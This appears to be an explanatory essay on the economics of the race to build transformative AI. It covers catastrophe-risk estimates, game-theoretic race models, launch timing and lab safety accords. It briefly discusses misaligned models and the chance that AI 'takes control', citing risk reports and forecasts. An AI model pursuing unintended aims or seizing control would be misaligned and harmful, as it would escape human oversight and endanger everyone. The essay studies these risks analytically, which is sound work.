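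A decision about launching depends on the risk of catastrophe if someone builds transformative AI, but some of these guesses also factor in the chance that no one does. The economist Jakub Growiec, who wrote the list, breaks the overall risk into steps. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds transformative AI, a 50 percent chance that it then takes control, and a 37 percent chance that it has harmful aims or later develops them. The overall risk is about 15 percent, but the figure to compare with Jones's and Bostrom's thresholds is the risk if someone does build it, which is 18.5 percent.

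With a curvature of 2 or 3, the researchers' median of 5 to 10 percent is above Jones's threshold if AI brings only rapid growth, but well below the threshold if AI also doubles lifespans. For people who accept the median, the decision therefore depends more on whether AI extends lives than on how much it raises incomes.

Assessments of existing AI models are more reassuring, but they concern much weaker systems. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the report in October and, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by thezvi, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support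 its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research.

A low risk rating can quickly become outdated when models are improving fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by thezvi, puts the speed-up at Anthropic that METR reported in November at 1.3 to 3 times. The rating also doesn't give a numerical probability. A 3 percent risk might sound low, but it would be too high for Jones's society with a curvature of 3 if AI didn't lengthen lives.

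### An old investor, a young worker and a future person

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and ten years of safety work would reduce it to 5 percent. An 80-year-old investor with eight years left on average has about a 29 percent chance of surviving the wait, under Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate. A 25-year-old worker has about a 99 percent chance.

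| | Chance of benefiting if launch is today | If launch is in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Investor aged 80 | 80% | 27% |
| Worker aged 25 | 80% | 94% |
| Person not yet born | 80% | 95% |

The investor has a strong personal reason to hurry, unless she cares more about her grandchildren than about her own chance of a cure. The worker should wait. Bostrom notes that sick and poor people also tend to gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time left. He adds that a policy prioritising the worst off would therefore favour speed.

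The richer people are, the less risk they would accept for more wealth. With a utility curvature of 2, someone who consumes twice the American average would accept at most a 7 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes half the average would accept up to 29 percent. Higher dividends therefore give a rich investor little reason to gamble, and her case for faster development depends on better medicine.

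The 29 percent figure for a low-earning worker assumes that she receives a share of the wealth. If she instead loses her job to AI and has a quarter less to spend, even a perfectly safe launch makes her worse off, unless she gains something else, such as better health. Whether the launch is worth the risk to her therefore depends on ownership and redistribution as much as on safety.

People who aren't born yet can't die while waiting, so for them even small improvements in safety are worth a long delay. Other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, limit how long that delay should be. If these dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of wiping out humanity each year, and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 percent. In Bostrom's basic model, the launch comes when that risk is 19 percent.

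Giving future people full weight would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on a principle that would require such sacrifices from its citizens. They think it doesn't need such a principle, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

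## Why would people finance a transition that could leave them worse off?

A government can weigh better medicine against the risk of extinction and decide for a whole country, but an individual investor can't. Suppose a saver with $10,000 to invest thinks superintelligence will probably make her life worse, but also expects AI companies to be very profitable. The four largest builders of data centres are investing about $730 billion this year, so withholding her money won't delay superintelligence or make it safer, and she would miss out on the profits. She therefore buys shares in AI companies, even though she would vote against building superintelligence. Similarly, the household in Chen's model buys AI shares as insurance but would pay to stop AI.

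AI laboratories face a similar choice, except that each is large enough to affect the others. In the table, two laboratories decide whether to race or hold back to do more safety work. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a laboratory and its investors.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5 each | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | 3 each |

If laboratory B holds back, laboratory A gets 8 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, B does the same, and both get 3 when they could have had 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A person who owned half of each laboratory would want both to hold back, but most people who own shares in several AI companies through a pension fund have no say in how fast those companies develop AI.

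Repeated play can change the result. Suppose the laboratories choose again every year, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A laboratory that races now gains 3 this year and loses 2 in every later year. It will hold back if it values a payoff next year at 60 percent or more of the same payoff this year. But if there is an even chance each year that somebody wins the race for good, a payoff next year can't be worth more than half of the same payoff this year, and both race.

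A promise to hold back doesn't help by itself, because each laboratory still gains by breaking it. A fine of 4 for racing would work, since a laboratory that raced alone would then get 4 instead of 8, but a fine of 2 would be too small. Someone also has to be able to detect racing and collect the fine. A laboratory with a large lead might hold back without any agreement, because its rival couldn't overtake it.

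### Speed against safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how large such a lead has to be. Each team in their model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. "Enmity" measures how much a team hates losing, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

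Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the other team can win by choosing just under 0.4. That gives it almost a 40 percent chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to a 70 percent chance of a safe victory by the leader, because it values the leader's victory half as much as its own. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.6, which is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, the leader has to lower it to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70 percent.

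*Racing to the precipice* also finds that additional teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The model is very simple, since teams choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to what others do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though they would all be better off if nobody succeeded.

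An invented example shows why firms don't stop. Ten firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, but there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which nobody wins and every firm loses 60. Each firm can expect 8 from the prize and a loss of 12 from the catastrophe, for a net loss of 4. If one firm drops out and the risk falls to 19 percent, that firm gives up its chance of the prize and expects to lose 11.4 instead of 4. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". With only three firms and the same risk, each could expect a gain of about 15.

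The number of firms also determines whether limits on computing power would help. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but raises it when there are many. A government could therefore reduce the risk by letting firms merge, but the remaining firms could charge customers more.

### How much faster is a race?

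*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much competition speeds up the last stage of AI development, from AI that can automate the engineering part of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A slower pace gives safety research more time.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the stage | Chance of catastrophe |
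|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint profits accepts another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 0.25 percentage points. That makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory demands a reduction of

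N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, here a half, and κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival improves the chance of winning it. With three laboratories and a κ of 0.075, the reduction has to be 8.25 points.

Of those 8.25 points, 0.75 come from discounting and from each laboratory bearing only a third of the harm it risks. The other 7.5 come from the prize. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, instead of 33 percent.

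These figures can't predict how fast real laboratories will race. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The laboratories in the model also earn nothing from customers during the race. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a real laboratory that slowed down would lose revenue much sooner.

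Safety rules without a limit on development speed achieve less than they seem to. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories race faster. One laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution, but in Gan's model they may speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving laboratory gets.

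### When rivals can slow down without a government

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful because the two firms in their model can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. There is no danger unless a firm gets ahead of it, but then both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 6 percent if both go no faster than safety work allows. The slower pace lowers growth by 4 percentage points, so both firms prefer it only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 4 percent. If the risk were 3 percent a year, two firms that cared only about profit would both prefer to race, even if the disaster would kill everyone.

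In their model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can last in between. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, rejects the usual comparison to that game, and a small change to the table shows how the comparison could be wrong. If the danger lowers the payoff for racing alone from 8 to 4, each laboratory does best to hold back when the other does and to race when the other races. The laboratories would then need to trust each other to hold back, but they wouldn't need a fine.

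Firms find it harder to trust each other when they can hide their best models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can build a larger lead when its rival takes longer to discover its new capability, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model chose only once and couldn't respond to what a rival did. Real laboratories can respond, so openness about internal models probably helps.

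In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often after falling behind. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Participants also risked only their own payoff, so the result is little evidence of how people would act when others are in danger.

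Countries may also have selfish reasons to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For a country that is sure to win and values victory at 100, racing makes sense if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, because the average loss is 75. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 150 and the country should pause. A country that expects its rival to race anyway has much less reason to pause, since it would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by the rival.

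### Saving for a share of the machines

Households can end up in a race too. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will one day replace all human labour and that people's wealth on that day will decide how much of the AI labour each of them controls. A household's share is proportional to

(its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

If λ (lambda) is 0, everyone gets the same share. If it is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much, and if it is 2, four times as much.

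Suppose ten households own $100,000 each, λ is 1, and the AI labour will earn $500,000 a year. Each household can expect $50,000 a year. If one of them saves another $10,000, its share rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, which adds about $4,500 a year. That is a return of about 45 percent a year, so all ten save another $10,000. Each household's share is then 10 percent again, and each has had $10,000 less to spend.

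The competition raises interest rates because only capital counts towards the share. Someone who lends money to a neighbour gives up the chance to buy capital with it, and wants compensation. The table shows real interest rates in the first year under two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. One is based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The other, from the forecasting site Metaculus, assigns a higher probability to its arriving in the next few years.

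| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 matters most. With a λ of 1, households start by saving about 80 percent of what the economy produces. The extra capital lowers the return on machines, but the interest rate stays high.

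Maresca calls the savings rates extreme, and no large country saves nearly that much. Thirty-year real rates in the United States were about 3.2 percent this November, a quarter of what the model implies. The households in the model all have the same wealth and believe the same forecasts, whereas most real savers have probably never thought about who will own AI labour. The model also assumes that saving does not affect when or whether AI arrives. If the extra savings paid for data centres, people who were only trying to protect themselves could bring the transition forward.

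### When a discovery makes everyone worse off

The two laboratories in the first table would each get 5 if nobody knew how to race. Once someone discovers a fast but dangerous method, both use it and each get 3. *A knowledge curse* (Basu and Weibull, 2024) shows that a group of rational people can end up worse off even when a discovery gives them no new options and only helps them understand their situation better.

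Suppose the dangerous method is already known but has only an even chance of working. If it works, the payoffs are those in the table. If it doesn't, a laboratory that uses it gets nothing, and one that holds back gets 5. A laboratory that races alone then gets 4 on average, so both hold back and get 5.

Suppose both laboratories learn whether the method works. They race and get 3 each if it does, and hold back and get 5 each if it doesn't, so their average payoff falls from 5 to 4. Yet each had reason to find out, because a laboratory that alone knew the answer would get 8 or 5, an average of 6.5. Investors may therefore pay for research that makes all of them poorer, and a laboratory that refuses to do the research is worse off if its rival goes ahead.

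### Could there be too little investment?

The race models mostly leave out what everyone else gains from AI. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, which suggests that private investors usually spend too little on new technology. Delay can also lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

Suppose a discovery costs a laboratory $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. If rivals copy it and the laboratory keeps only $7 billion, it won't do the research, and the world misses a gain of $90 billion. Suppose instead that the laboratory can keep $20 billion, but the research adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to Americans alone is about $340 billion, but the laboratory goes ahead because it still makes a $10 billion profit. For the research to be worthwhile, the risk would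 have to be below about 1 in 38,000.

So harmless uses of AI can get too little money and dangerous ones too much. Pinter similarly found that investment could be too high in one industry and too low in another. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds errors in both directions within a single market. Firms may release AI too early to be first, or they may wait to learn from their rivals' mistakes. If every firm waits, customers get a useful product too late.

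Spillovers can also strengthen the case for a slowdown. American laboratories often say that China would overtake them if they held back. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. American laboratories would then lose less of their lead by holding back, though China could still catch up.

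### What the public, economists and employees want

In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Many of them also finance it through their investments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at about 40 percent. A worker who moved her pension out of AI shares would hardly slow AI development, so keeping them isn't hypocritical. But a slowdown that lowered share prices would cost her money, which could weaken her support for it.

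The economists and technology leaders who signed *We Must Act Now* in July wrote that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. They called for research, policies and institutions to prepare for it, but not for a slower pace. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that the statement names no specific measures. That made it easier for people with very different interests to sign, including OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, whom The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists as a signatory.

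Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune, these methods are for use only if a slowdown becomes necessary. By September, Pachocki was hoping for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had common safety standards (quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

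The companies have since agreed to less than that. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The accord could still make AI safer, but each company gains as much from racing as before.

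In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so we can't tell from it how common either view is.

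OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. That morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time, though the report may not have been the reason. Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow development, because a laboratory can still use its best model privately to build the next one. Its rivals also can't see how far ahead it is.
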